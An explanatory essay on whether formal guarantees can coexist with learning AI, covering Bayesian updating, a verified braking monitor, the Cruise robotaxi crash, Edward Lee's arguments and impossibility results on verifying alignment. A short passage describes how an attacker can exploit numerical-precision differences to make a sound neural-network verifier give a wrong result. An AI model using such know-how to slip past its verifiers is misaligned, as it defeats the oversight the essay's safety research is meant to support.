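# Are certainty and intelligence incompatible? Bayesian updating, formal verification and guarantees for systems that learn

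## What certainty, learning and verification mean in this dispute

Engineers who build self-driving cars would like proof that a car will never do certain things, such as run into the back of a stationary queue of traffic. They also want it to behave sensibly in situations that nobody wrote down in advance, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light or another collision throws a pedestrian into the lane. They use mathematical proof for the first goal and machine learning for the second. A proof needs an exact description of the car and its surroundings, but Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2020) point out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that designers often use learning precisely because a system's surroundings are too complex and uncertain to describe exactly.

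People disagree about whether one system can satisfy both wishes. Much of the disagreement depends on the words "certainty", "learning", "verification" and "guarantee", each of which has a technical meaning and at least one looser meaning that gets mixed in with it.

### Belief and evidence

Bayesian accounts of knowledge treat belief as a matter of degree. Someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a degree of belief, or credence, of 0.8 in it, and the credences over a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities must sum to 1. On this view, probability measures what a person does not know, whether or not the world is random. The engineer Edward A. Lee (2024) calls himself a Bayesian of this sort in *Certainty or Intelligence*, a talk about this conflict. His example of a claim is "The car will stay in the lane", and his example of evidence is that the car followed a particular trajectory.

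Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the claim, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the claim before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. P(E) is the probability of the evidence whether or not the claim is true, and it must be greater than zero. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the claim given the evidence.

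The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of an American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000. Let H be the claim that this person died during the year. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans did, so the prior, P(H), is 0.0087. Now suppose we learn E, that the person was 75 or older. Of the 2.4 million who died, 1.36 million were that old, so P(E | H) is about 0.57. Of the whole population, 16.6 million were that old, so P(E) is about 0.0604. The posterior, P(H | E), is 0.57 × 0.0087 / 0.0604, or 0.082. Learning the person's age raises the probability that they died from under 1 per cent to about 8 per cent, and a further fact, such as a hospital record, would change it again.

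So far this is only arithmetic relating four numbers. It becomes a rule for learning with one more step, which philosophers call conditioning. When E is everything a person has just learned, the new probability of any claim should equal its old probability given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as a procedure that sets the probability of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. In the example, removing the 258.4 million younger Americans leaves 16.6 million, of whom 1.36 million died. Dividing 1.36 by 16.6 again gives 0.082.

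Certainty, in the strict sense, is a degree of belief of exactly 1 in a claim, or exactly 0 in its negation. A degree of belief of 0.999999 is high confidence. It differs from certainty by only one in a million, but strong enough evidence can lower it to almost any value, while conditioning leaves 1 and 0 unchanged. So when engineers call themselves certain, it matters whether their degree of belief is 1 or only close to 1.

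Learning is a change of belief or behaviour in response to data. Bayesian conditioning changes beliefs, while training a neural network changes how it behaves. The training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit the data better, and it need not compute a posterior probability for any statement. A car that brakes earlier after such training has learned in the behavioural sense, whether or not it has beliefs. An argument that starts from Bayes' rule and ends with a claim about machines must at some point move from a claim about changing beliefs to one about changing behaviour.

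### A braking controller and its proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions. In the usual set-up, as Seshia and colleagues describe it, a program called the verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property, and returns yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails.

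Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, work through an example small enough to follow by hand. A car drives along its lane towards a critical position, such as a red light or the rear of a stopped vehicle. A driving algorithm, possibly a trained one, proposes an acceleration. A much simpler safety controller then either passes the proposal on or replaces it with full braking. Engineers call this arrangement a runtime monitor. The proof concerns the safety controller, so the driving algorithm can be completely opaque.

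The system model begins with some school physics: position changes at the rate of the speed v, speed changes at the rate of the acceleration, and the car never reverses. At least once every T seconds the safety controller compares the distance d to the critical position with a minimal safe distance:

D = vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

A is the strongest acceleration that the driving algorithm can propose, and B is the strongest braking available. The first two terms give the distance the car travels if it accelerates at A until the controller next acts, and the last term gives the distance it then needs to stop. If d is at least D, the controller allows the proposed acceleration. Otherwise the car brakes at B. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), A is 2 metres per second squared, B is 5 metres per second squared and T is 0.1 seconds. The car needs 40 metres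 to stop and D is 42.8 metres, so the controller intervenes when d is almost three metres more than the stopping distance, or less.

The explicit assumptions are that the car starts with enough room to stop (d is at least v²/(2B)), that the driving algorithm keeps its proposals within their limits, and that the critical position never appears nearer than the stopping distance. The last assumption excludes cases such as a child running out two metres ahead, when no controller could stop in time. Other assumptions are implicit in the equations: the brakes deliver B at once, and the controller uses the true position and speed.

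The specification, the precise statement of the property, is short. Whenever the car is at or beyond the critical position, its speed is zero.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at every moment of the system's operation. The invariant here is that d is at least v²/(2B), which means the car always has room to stop. It holds at the start by assumption, and each cycle of the controller preserves it. If the controller lets a proposal through, even the worst acceleration leaves room to stop, because the last term of D reserves that room. If the controller brakes, d and v²/(2B) both shrink at v metres per second, so the stopping distance cannot exceed d. The invariant also implies the specification. At or past the critical position, d is zero or negative, and v²/(2B) cannot be negative, so v must be zero.

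Each cycle starts from the condition that the last one preserved, so the result covers a drive of any length. Selvaraj and colleagues proved it in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. They left A, B and T as symbols, so one proof covers all positive values.

Formal verification proves that if its assumptions hold, the model never violates the specification. That conditional deserves a probability of 1 if anything does. "This car will not hit the queue" is a different claim, and its probability depends on tyres, sensors and weather. On an icy road where the brakes manage only 2 metres per second squared, the same car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply there because its assumptions no longer hold.

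Even a small change to the model can matter. Selvaraj and colleagues also verify a less cautious controller, whose distance formula uses the proposed acceleration instead of the worst case A. A careless version of that formula fails when the proposed braking is gentle and would stop the car partway through a cycle, because the car may pass the critical position before it stops. If the modeller adds one line requiring every cycle to last exactly T seconds, the faulty controller can be correctly proved safe in the model, because the model no longer contains the moments at which it fails.

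The method also works on larger examples. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a highway car controlled by a neural network. They proved that a car never collides in a single lane, however long the trip, if its controller respects certain constraints. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) proved safety properties for an abstract model of the steering and speed controller in Autoware, an open-source driving platform used on real roads.

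*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that rejects every design is sound and one that approves every design is complete. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify an unsafe design, whereas incompleteness at worst leads to the rejection of a safe one.

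Many verifiers for neural networks give up completeness because exact methods scale poorly. They compute bounds that are sure to enclose the network's true outputs and check those bounds instead. Suppose a steering command must never exceed 5 degrees, and the network's commands never exceed 4. If the verifier can only show that they stay below 6, it cannot prove that this safe network follows the rule, and it has to return what *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, calls a "don't know". Soundness is also relative to a model, as the title *No Soundness in the Real World* suggests. Verifiers commonly analyze a network in full numerical precision, but the deployed copy may compute differently, and an attacker can use the difference to make a verifier that is sound in theory give a wrong result.

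### Three things called a guarantee

The braking theorem is proved for all inputs, meaning every proposal the driving algorithm could make and every permitted position of the obstacle. It involves no probabilities, and its guarantee can fail only if one of its assumptions is false.

Some proofs instead bound the probability of failure. These suit noisy systems, such as those subject to gusts of wind or sensor jitter. In an abstract in ISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* (2024), the computer scientist Thomas Henzinger lists stochastic barrier functions among the mathematical objects that serve as certificates here. Such a function of the system's state is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value that never rises as the system runs. If it starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.001. This bound is a theorem, as certain as the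 braking result, but a crash would not refute it. It also depends on the probabilities in the model. Seshia and colleagues warn that probabilities learned from data are estimates of how the environment behaves, and that engineers should carry the uncertainty through the verification.

Testing gives a statistical estimate. Suppose a car makes 10,000 independent emergency stops on a test track and every one succeeds. A standard calculation then excludes, at 95% confidence, any failure rate above roughly 3 in 10,000. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over many uses; turning it into a degree of belief about this particular car requires a prior. Testing requires no model of the car's internals, which is a great advantage with a large neural network, but it assumes that stops on the road will resemble those on the track. If the track was dry and the road is wet, the estimate may be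 of very little use. Engineers call such a difference between the data behind a guarantee and the data met in use a distribution shift. Rare events are also difficult to assess by testing. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, draws on a 2016 paper about how many miles of driving it would take to demonstrate reliability, and concludes that comparing the road records of self-driving cars and people will not be enough.

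In everyday speech, people call all of these guarantees that the car is safe. A sceptic who denies that AI can have the first may not object to the third, so an engineer who announces a guarantee should say which one it is.

### Learned systems and learning systems

A guarantee applies to a particular system, so it matters whether that system changes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. Learned AI is trained before release and stays fixed in operation, so its developer can assess it as part of the design. If the developer later retrains it on data from service, the new version goes through assurance again. Learning AI keeps changing while in use. Nobody can qualify each version, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a research topic. Some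 specialists call the two kinds offline and online learning, but the FAA avoids those terms because "online" might suggest an internet connection.

The word "adaptability" tends to blur the distinction between a learned system and a learning one. In the talk, Lee asks for adaptability to circumstances not previously seen. A learned system can have some of that with every weight frozen: it may brake correctly for a kind of vehicle that appeared nowhere in its training data. Because the network hasn't changed, any proof about it still holds afterwards. A learning system might change its weights after the encounter, and a proof about the old network would then not cover the new one.

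### Where the question was posed

Lee, an emeritus professor at Berkeley who has spent much of his career on deterministic models for machines that combine software with physical processes, holds that certainty and intelligence are incompatible goals. He presented this view to engineers in a keynote at the DATE 2024 conference, "Certainty or Intelligence: Pick One!", repeated it at the Topos Institute's colloquium that April, and followed with a paper, *Certainty vs. Intelligence* (2024), at a conference in Crete in the autumn. Seshia and colleagues, two of the three also at Berkeley, represent the position that formal methods can certify systems containing AI. They aim for "strong, ideally provable" assurance against mathematical requirements, though they concede that a proof of unconditional safety is probably out of reach. A third camp asks for graded confidence, a justified probability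 below 1 that a system is safe enough. In *CPS meets Philosophy*, the computer scientist John Rushby gives the simplest form of this approach, which is to accept a claim C on evidence E when P(C | E) exceeds a chosen threshold. He adds that this probability is difficult to estimate.

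## Edward Lee's case that certainty excludes intelligence

Lee (2024) observed in the abstract of his DATE keynote that engineers prize certainty in safety-critical systems and regulators sometimes require it. He thinks certainty is incompatible with intelligence. His paper *Certainty vs. Intelligence* gives his reasons most fully. They begin with a few lines of algebra and become bolder, ending with the claim that people invented logic because it helped them predict things.

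### Intelligence as adaptation

Lee starts from a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. In their formula, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is how well the agent can expect to do in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, so simpler environments get more weight.

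Lee drops the formula because it assumes that a computer program could reproduce any environment, which he argues no experiment could test. He agrees with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright that some truths about the world may be impossible to state formally. But he keeps the idea that an intelligent agent copes with many kinds of surroundings, and city streets present many. To cope, the agent must adapt, which Lee treats as a form of learning, an ability to improve from observations. A being that already knew every fact, including future ones, would have nothing to learn and so would not count as intelligent. This odd consequence does not trouble Lee, because the physicist David Wolpert proved that no device inside the physical world can predict that world perfectly.

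The step from coping to learning is weaker than it looks. Legg and Hutter's agent is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen so far and returns its next action. The rule stays fixed as its inputs change, so a learned system could score very highly even if its program were frozen at release.

### The argument Lee calls trivial

Let A be the event that a pedestrian is under the car, and B the event that the car has hit a pedestrian. Suppose the designers have proved that nobody could fit under the car, so they set the prior, P(A), to 0. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so the posterior, P(A | B), is also 0, and the car assigns no probability to a person being underneath even after it has hit someone. A prior of 1 can't change either, because if A is certain, then P(B | A) equals P(B), the two cancel, and the posterior is 1.

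If the prior is very small instead, evidence can still raise the probability substantially. Suppose the designers had set P(A) at one in ten million, the car hits a pedestrian on one trip in a million, and anyone underneath the car must have been hit by it. Hitting a pedestrian then raises the probability of A to one in ten.

Lee calls this argument trivial and asks on one slide whether Bayes' law is the real reason for the conflict. The algebra is correct, but it shows only that evidence cannot change someone's belief in the particular proposition they were certain about.

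### What the Cruise car inferred

The example of the pedestrian under the car comes from a real accident. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) published the report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a redacted engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent attached. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) used these documents to reconstruct the sequence of events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

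The woman crossed against the signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her six metres.

Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide. It lost track of her about a second after the Nissan struck her, and then recognized her only intermittently. The car braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead. Exponent's analysis, whose key passages the engineer Dan Luu copied out, found that an inaccurate track placed the woman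 at the side of the car at the moment of impact, so the collision detection system registered a side impact. A side impact called for a milder response than a frontal one, and the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. According to Cruise's own summary, a mapping error also contributed, in which the software failed to recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane.

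The car received further evidence while it was moving. According to Koopman, a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the motion, and a front wheel began to spin. According to Luu, the car's systems attributed this to a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car, which might otherwise have gone on for 30 metres.

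A prior of zero describes the Cruise accident poorly. The published findings do not show that the software assigned any probability to a person being under the car, or that anyone had proved it impossible. In Lee's version, the car correctly registers that it hit a pedestrian but cannot draw the right conclusion, whereas the Cruise software had bad evidence. A reasoner with sensible priors, told that the woman was beside the car, would also have thought the space underneath was probably clear. The collision between the Nissan and the woman comes closest to a zero prior. A possibility that a model leaves out behaves like one with probability 0, because conditioning only redistributes probability among the possibilities the model contains. But leaving something out is an oversight, and it doesn't provide the certainty that engineers want from a proof.

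Exponent reported no hardware or software failure. Koopman calls what went wrong a functional insufficiency, meaning that the parts worked as designed but the design was not good enough for the situation. He advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. The redacted passages could also contain a rule that fits Lee's description better.

Lee counts the recall that followed as learning, and sees an advantage over people in the way one car's accident can improve a whole fleet. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation with its *ODI Resume* (2025). According to that document, the recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise stated that with the new software the car would have stayed where it was. If this was learning, engineers did it between software releases, and the reported effect was to make the car do less after a collision.

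### Models that must fit the world

The crash fits Lee's next argument much better. Lee starts from the point that a proof gives certainty only about a model, and then distinguishes two ways of using models. With an engineering model, people require the physical thing to conform to the model, so a manufacturer throws away a chip that departs from its specification. With a scientific model, people require the model to conform to the thing. If pedestrians don't behave as a model of them predicts, the model has to be replaced. The statistician George Box said that all models are wrong but some are useful, which applies to scientific models. For engineering models, Lee reverses the remark and says that all physical systems are wrong, but some are useful.

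The braking proof by Selvaraj and colleagues relies on models of both kinds. The braking strength B is largely an engineering matter, since a manufacturer can build brakes to reach it and replace those that don't. The assumption that no obstacle appears within the stopping distance is a claim about the world. In San Francisco the woman entered the lane about 6.6 metres ahead of a car doing 8.2 metres per second. With the earlier example's braking of 5 metres per second squared, that car needs 6.8 metres to stop. The assumption fails by 20 centimetres and the theorem no longer applies. (The real car could evidently brake harder, because Koopman reports that braking at that instant would have avoided her entirely.)

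Given the woman's correct position, a controller that met that proof's specification would not have made the second movement, pulling forward over her. The proof assumes that this position is correct, and the Cruise software had it wrong.

Nobody can design the other drivers, the pedestrians or the weather, so models of an open road are scientific models. Lee expects them to remain approximate and incomplete. A system that has to work on such a road must therefore learn. Learning changes the system while it is in use, which undermines any certainty its designers had established beforehand. This argument is stronger than the one from Bayes' rule because it does not require anyone to hold a belief with probability exactly 1.

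### Why knowing the program is not enough

Lee himself raises the obvious objection that certainty about an AI's program should bring certainty about the AI. A neural network is software, software is an engineering model, and a modest processor can perform billions of operations a second for years without a mistake.

Lee answers that the arithmetic is perfectly knowable, but people can learn almost nothing they want to know from it. He compares relying on it to explaining Russia's war against Ukraine by the laws of physics. In his slides, he defines an explanation as a short algorithm whose rules people have agreed on. It has to be short because people can follow only a few steps of reasoning over very little data, a limit the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. A trillion multiplications that end in a refused loan are an algorithm, but one too long to explain the refusal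 to anyone.

Asking the AI for its reasons does not solve the problem either. Lee and a visiting researcher, Moez Ben Haj Hmida, gave ChatGPT legal cases and asked it to explain various possible decisions. It could usually produce a convincing explanation for any of them, which is a good reason to distrust all its explanations.

Formal methods escape the human limit, since a computer can check a proof far too long for a person to read. Lee objects that they can handle only very small neural networks, and he calls it "delusional" to expect them to catch up with modern AI. This is the premise of his most vulnerable to later developments, because it is a judgement about the tools of 2024. It also concerns proofs about the network itself, whereas the highway proof by Prebet and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by covering any controller that keeps within certain constraints.

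### Logic as a product of prediction

In the last part of his argument, Lee suggests that prediction is the foundation of intelligence, and that logic and mathematics evolved in people because they improved predictions. He calls this part radical and expects many readers to reject it. People usually suppose that logic and mathematics are the foundation of intelligence.

Lee's main evidence is the large language model. Such a model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, yet it learned to do arithmetic, algebra and programming. The models made human-looking arithmetic mistakes on hardware that makes none, so these abilities did not come from the hardware. Lee cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 failed to simplify an algebraic expression, then succeeded when asked to break the work into steps. His slides compare the errors of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 to those of a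 four-year-old, a fifteen-year-old and a graduate student, respectively. Newer models make far fewer such errors, which if anything supports his claim that reasoning can develop from prediction.

Lee finds prediction even in simple animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and some of the connections between them carry copies of its muscle signals back to its sensory neurons. This lets the worm discount sensations that its own movements cause, which amounts to predicting them. In an interview, Lee and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Edward A. Lee* (2025), he also suggests that the human brain may be fundamentally a prediction engine.

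Lee also thinks that certainty requires causes, and he doubts that every event has one. In earlier work he constructed a sequence of deterministic models of colliding bodies whose limit is not deterministic, so the same cause can have several outcomes. He concedes that this result is about models, not reality, but he takes it as a reason to allow for events without causes.

Lee concludes from this, in the abstract that ISoLA published, that the certainty of logic and mathematics "cannot be about systems that exhibit intelligence". That does not follow from their origin, because where a tool came from does not determine what it can examine. People used their brains to invent the microscope, and they use microscopes to study brains. The braking theorem likewise holds for its model whether people discovered mathematics or invented it. Lee's thesis does support a weaker conclusion. If intelligence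 were made of logic, a hard enough search should find a compact logical account of any intelligent system. If it is made of prediction, there may be no such account, and so nothing short and general on which to base a proof about the whole system.

Lee's discussion of prediction includes a remark about chatbots that is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. The "P" in GPT stands for "pre-trained", meaning that the model's parameters do not change in response to its users. He thinks OpenAI is wise to prevent this feedback, because a chatbot that learned from the public would be impossible to predict or control, as Microsoft found with one in 2016. He suggests that the missing interaction may be the only remaining gap between ChatGPT and true intelligence, and he expects researchers to close it. Yet he also writes that today's machines unmistakably behave in ways that nobody can distinguish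 from human intelligence, and they do this with fixed parameters. Either a system can be very intelligent without learning in deployment, in which case engineers can have intelligence and still keep the fixed object that a proof requires, or ChatGPT falls well short of intelligence and provides weaker support for his thesis about prediction.

### How strictly to take "pick one"

Lee suggests in his paper that certainty and intelligence may be incompatible, but he is blunter in his talk. On a slide near the end, he declares them contradictory and jokes, "I'm quite certain about that". By his own argument, if he were certain, no evidence could change his mind. On the next three slides, he offers ways of dealing with the contradiction.

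One approach is to treat AI as a sensor. A network detects what is around the car, and conventional software decides what to do, allowing for errors in the detections. Engineers have long experience with noisy sensors, and Lee says this works for perception. In the Cruise crash, by contrast, the software acted on a single classification, "side impact", as if it were a fact. A design that treated it as a noisy reading would have still considered a frontal impact possible, which would have given the car a reason to wait.

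Lee also proposes limiting what an AI can do, much as flight-envelope protection stops pilots from taking an aircraft outside its safe limits. The braking controller of Selvaraj and colleagues does this, and it is the strongest counterexample to "pick one". The driving algorithm can keep learning because the controller that limits its proposals stays fixed. Designers can then choose between certainty and intelligence for each component, so a single car can contain both.

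Someone must be able to state such limits in advance, and enforcing them requires facts about the surroundings, which a driverless car gets largely from AI perception. The limits also take away some of the flexibility that made AI attractive. A rule never to move after a collision would have kept the car in San Francisco from dragging the woman. But it would also leave cars stopped in traffic, and Koopman notes that Cruise had already drawn intense criticism for vehicles that blocked the streets.

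Lee's remaining suggestion is to use theorem provers and exhaustive checking to gain what he describes as confidence in a model, not in a system. He repeats on the same slide that these methods show no promise of scaling to deep networks. His suggestion concedes little to his opponents, few of whom claim that a proof covers the physical car.

The three remedies do not refute the narrower thesis that nobody can be strictly certain how a whole intelligent system will behave in an open environment. Lee's later statement of the problem moves towards this thesis. In *IPN Colloquium 3*, the abstract of an online lecture in September 2025, Lee (2025) still postulates that the certainty of rigorous engineering may be incompatible with intelligence, but he ends by asking how to gain the advantages of intelligence "with acceptable risk", much as advocates of graded confidence do. His definition of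 trust in the interview with Steffen likewise requires confidence that another's actions will do no harm, and does not mention certainty.

His other recent work pursues the idea of interaction. He gave a keynote called "Will Embodied AI Become Sentient?" at AISoLA's 2025 conference (recording listed in AISoLA, *Now available*, 2025), and a talk under the same title in Dortmund. In *Will Embodied AI Become Sentient?*, Lee considers robots that act in order to sense as well as sensing in order to act. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he argues that a robot that intervenes in the world can reason about causes in a way that a passive observer cannot, and that it may become reasonable to hold such a robot accountable for its actions. He draws on other results in computer science to argue that some knowledge is purely subjective, with no outward sign. He concludes that embodied robots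 may therefore become sentient, and that people could never know for sure. The talk is about sentience, but if he is right about hidden knowledge, an inspector watching a robot from outside could also miss things that bear on its safety.

Lee again objects to treating environments as computable in his keynote for the 2026 symposium, "Is Information Digital? A Defense of Reality". In the abstract on ISoLA's page, he argues that the physical world contains information that no digital representation can capture, and that observation alone can never acquire more than a small part of it. A robot, like a child, may have to get on a bicycle to learn to ride one. If Lee is right, every digital model of a street omits something, but some proofs can tolerate the omission. The braking theorem, for example, doesn't need a complete description of the street as long as a few bounds hold.

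## Mathematical arguments that guarantees and generality conflict

Lee's argument depends on how little people can know about streets and pedestrians. Other writers reach a similar conclusion without relying on claims about the physical world. They use computability theory, which studies what no program can do however long it runs, and complexity theory, which studies what no program can do quickly. If they are right, even a perfect model of the street would not be enough, because no general method could check the software.

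### What no program can decide about all programs

Alan Turing proved in 1936, in slightly different terms, that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost any question about behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, can still be easy.

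*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reproduces the standard proof, which relies on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever issues a steering command above 5 degrees. To find out whether some program M stops, we could write a new program that runs M without issuing any of M's steering commands, and commands 10 degrees if M stops. The new program exceeds 5 degrees if and only if M stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the checker cannot exist.

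Some writers draw sweeping conclusions from results like this. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2016) combined them with an older worry about regress. He argued that nobody ever gets a 100% guarantee, because anyone who trusts a proof must also trust the program that checked it, then whatever checked that program, and so on. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected dozens of impossibility theorems and concluded that those about deduction, including Rice's, rule out 100% guarantees of security.

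Rice's theorem does not support such a broad conclusion. It rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and sure to finish on every program. Proofs about particular programs, such as the braking controller, are still possible, and so is a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know".

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use the logical form of the claims to explain what is left. "A failure exists" is a Σ1 statement, meaning that one example is enough to establish it, and anyone can check the example by running the program on that input. "No failure exists" is a Π1 statement, a claim about every input and every number of steps, so no list of passed tests can establish it. But "a proof of safety exists" is again Σ1, because a proof is a single finite object that a computer can check. A proof can cover infinitely many runs without going through them, as the braking controller's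 invariant does.

An engineer can therefore search for a failure and for a safety proof at the same time, and finding either one shows whether the program is safe. But no procedure can decide safety for every program, so for some programs neither search succeeds. These programs are safe, because the search would eventually find any failure, but they have no safety proof in the engineer's formal theory, whichever theory the engineer uses.

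Better search doesn't remove this limit. Kang and Kim prove that if a search program proposes candidate failures and stops after a number of tries it can compute in advance, it will report "nothing found" for infinitely many programs that do fail. This holds even for an AI trained on every known exploit, although such an AI would find more failures in the same number of tries. They advise designing a system so that a safety proof exists before deployment, instead of building it first and hoping to find a proof later.

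### Finite machines and the cost of checking

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem does not apply to them. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and a checker with enough time could go through every state the machine can reach. But as Kang and Kim point out, real machines have billions of bits, so the check would take too much computation to carry out.

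Neural networks are the best-studied case. Many are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For any fixed pattern of which units pass their number on and which output zero, the network is a linear formula, so it is easy to check a linear limit on its output. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can be as high as 2³⁰⁰ for a network with 300 units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

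In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this verification problem, deciding whether some input within given limits makes the network's output break a given linear limit, is NP-complete. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) builds on this result. Such an input is quick to check once someone supplies it, but finding one can be very hard. A method that was fast for every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as timetabling and packing, for which none is known. Most specialists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has settled the question, which is known as P versus NP.

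NP-completeness describes the worst cases as networks grow, and a particular network may still be easy to verify. Agarwal's test network has two inputs and one layer of 32 ReLU units, which gives about 4.3 billion conceivable on-off patterns. But each unit switches along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. A laptop could check them all almost instantly. How well practical verifiers handle larger networks depends on the network and the property.

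Agarwal also notes that Rice's theorem does not strictly cover deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. The relevant result for these models is the one about computational complexity.

### A program that consults its own checker

Letting a verifier say "don't know" has its own drawback, as Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) show in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. By their definitions, a system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may abstain, and it is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

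Let A be a system that examines programs and replies "always stops", "does not always stop" or "don't know". Now consider a program G that asks A about G itself. (A program can obtain its own text by a standard trick.) If A replies "always stops", G loops forever. If A gives any other reply, G stops at once. The argument then takes four steps:

1. If A replied "always stops", G would loop forever and the reply would be false. An accurate system never gives a false reply, so A does not give this one.
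2. A must therefore give another reply, and G stops.
3. G does always stop, so "does not always stop" would be false too, and A has to say "don't know".
4. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow these steps, and so has a short proof that G always stops.

A has failed on an instance that the people who trust it can solve. This version assumes that A always replies eventually. The full proof avoids this assumption by having the program inspect a record of A's computation instead of running A. Training a new system to recognize G fixes only that case, because the new system fails on another program of the same kind.

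The human advantage is peculiar, though, because A could write out the same four steps and state that G stops if A is accurate. A just cannot assert that G stops, because that would make G loop. The same problem can arise for a person. If a program is built to query Alice about itself and loop when she answers that it stops, Bob can trust Alice and prove that it stops, but Alice can't say so without being wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. By their definition, however, one such instance is enough to deny a system human-level reasoning, and Alice would fail the same test.

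The theorem also depends on treating trust as certainty. Someone who is 99.9% confident that A is accurate has the same confidence that G stops, but no proof. Panigrahy and Sharan relax the demand for accuracy by considering a system whose stated probabilities of halting need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. They construct a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains. In that version, people must still assume with certainty that the system is calibrated.

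The theorem has a finite version, so the fact that real computers are finite does not fully answer it. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within T steps by running it for T steps. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program for which an accurate system needs almost that long, while people who trust the system have a proof that is only a few lines long, however large T is.

All these instances are programs that refer to the system checking them. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem doesn't prevent such a system from verifying a braking controller, for example, because the controller doesn't refer to the verifier. They also speculate that programs that do may become plausible as general-purpose systems spread.

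### Verifiers that only ask questions

Agarwal combines several of these limits into a trilemma about certifying that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended on every possible input. No verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. A verifier can have any two of these properties: an exhaustive solver lacks only tractability, a method that computes bounds lacks only completeness, and a program that approves everything lacks only soundness.

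Agarwal offers two supposedly independent reasons for the trilemma. The first is that the computation is hard, which follows from Rice's theorem and the NP-completeness result. The second is statistical. A fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system will behave perfectly on all of them.

Her example of the statistical barrier is a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than its single parameter θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two values. A verifier that queries only inputs outside that range gets the same answers from both, so it must either certify the misaligned classifier or reject the aligned one.

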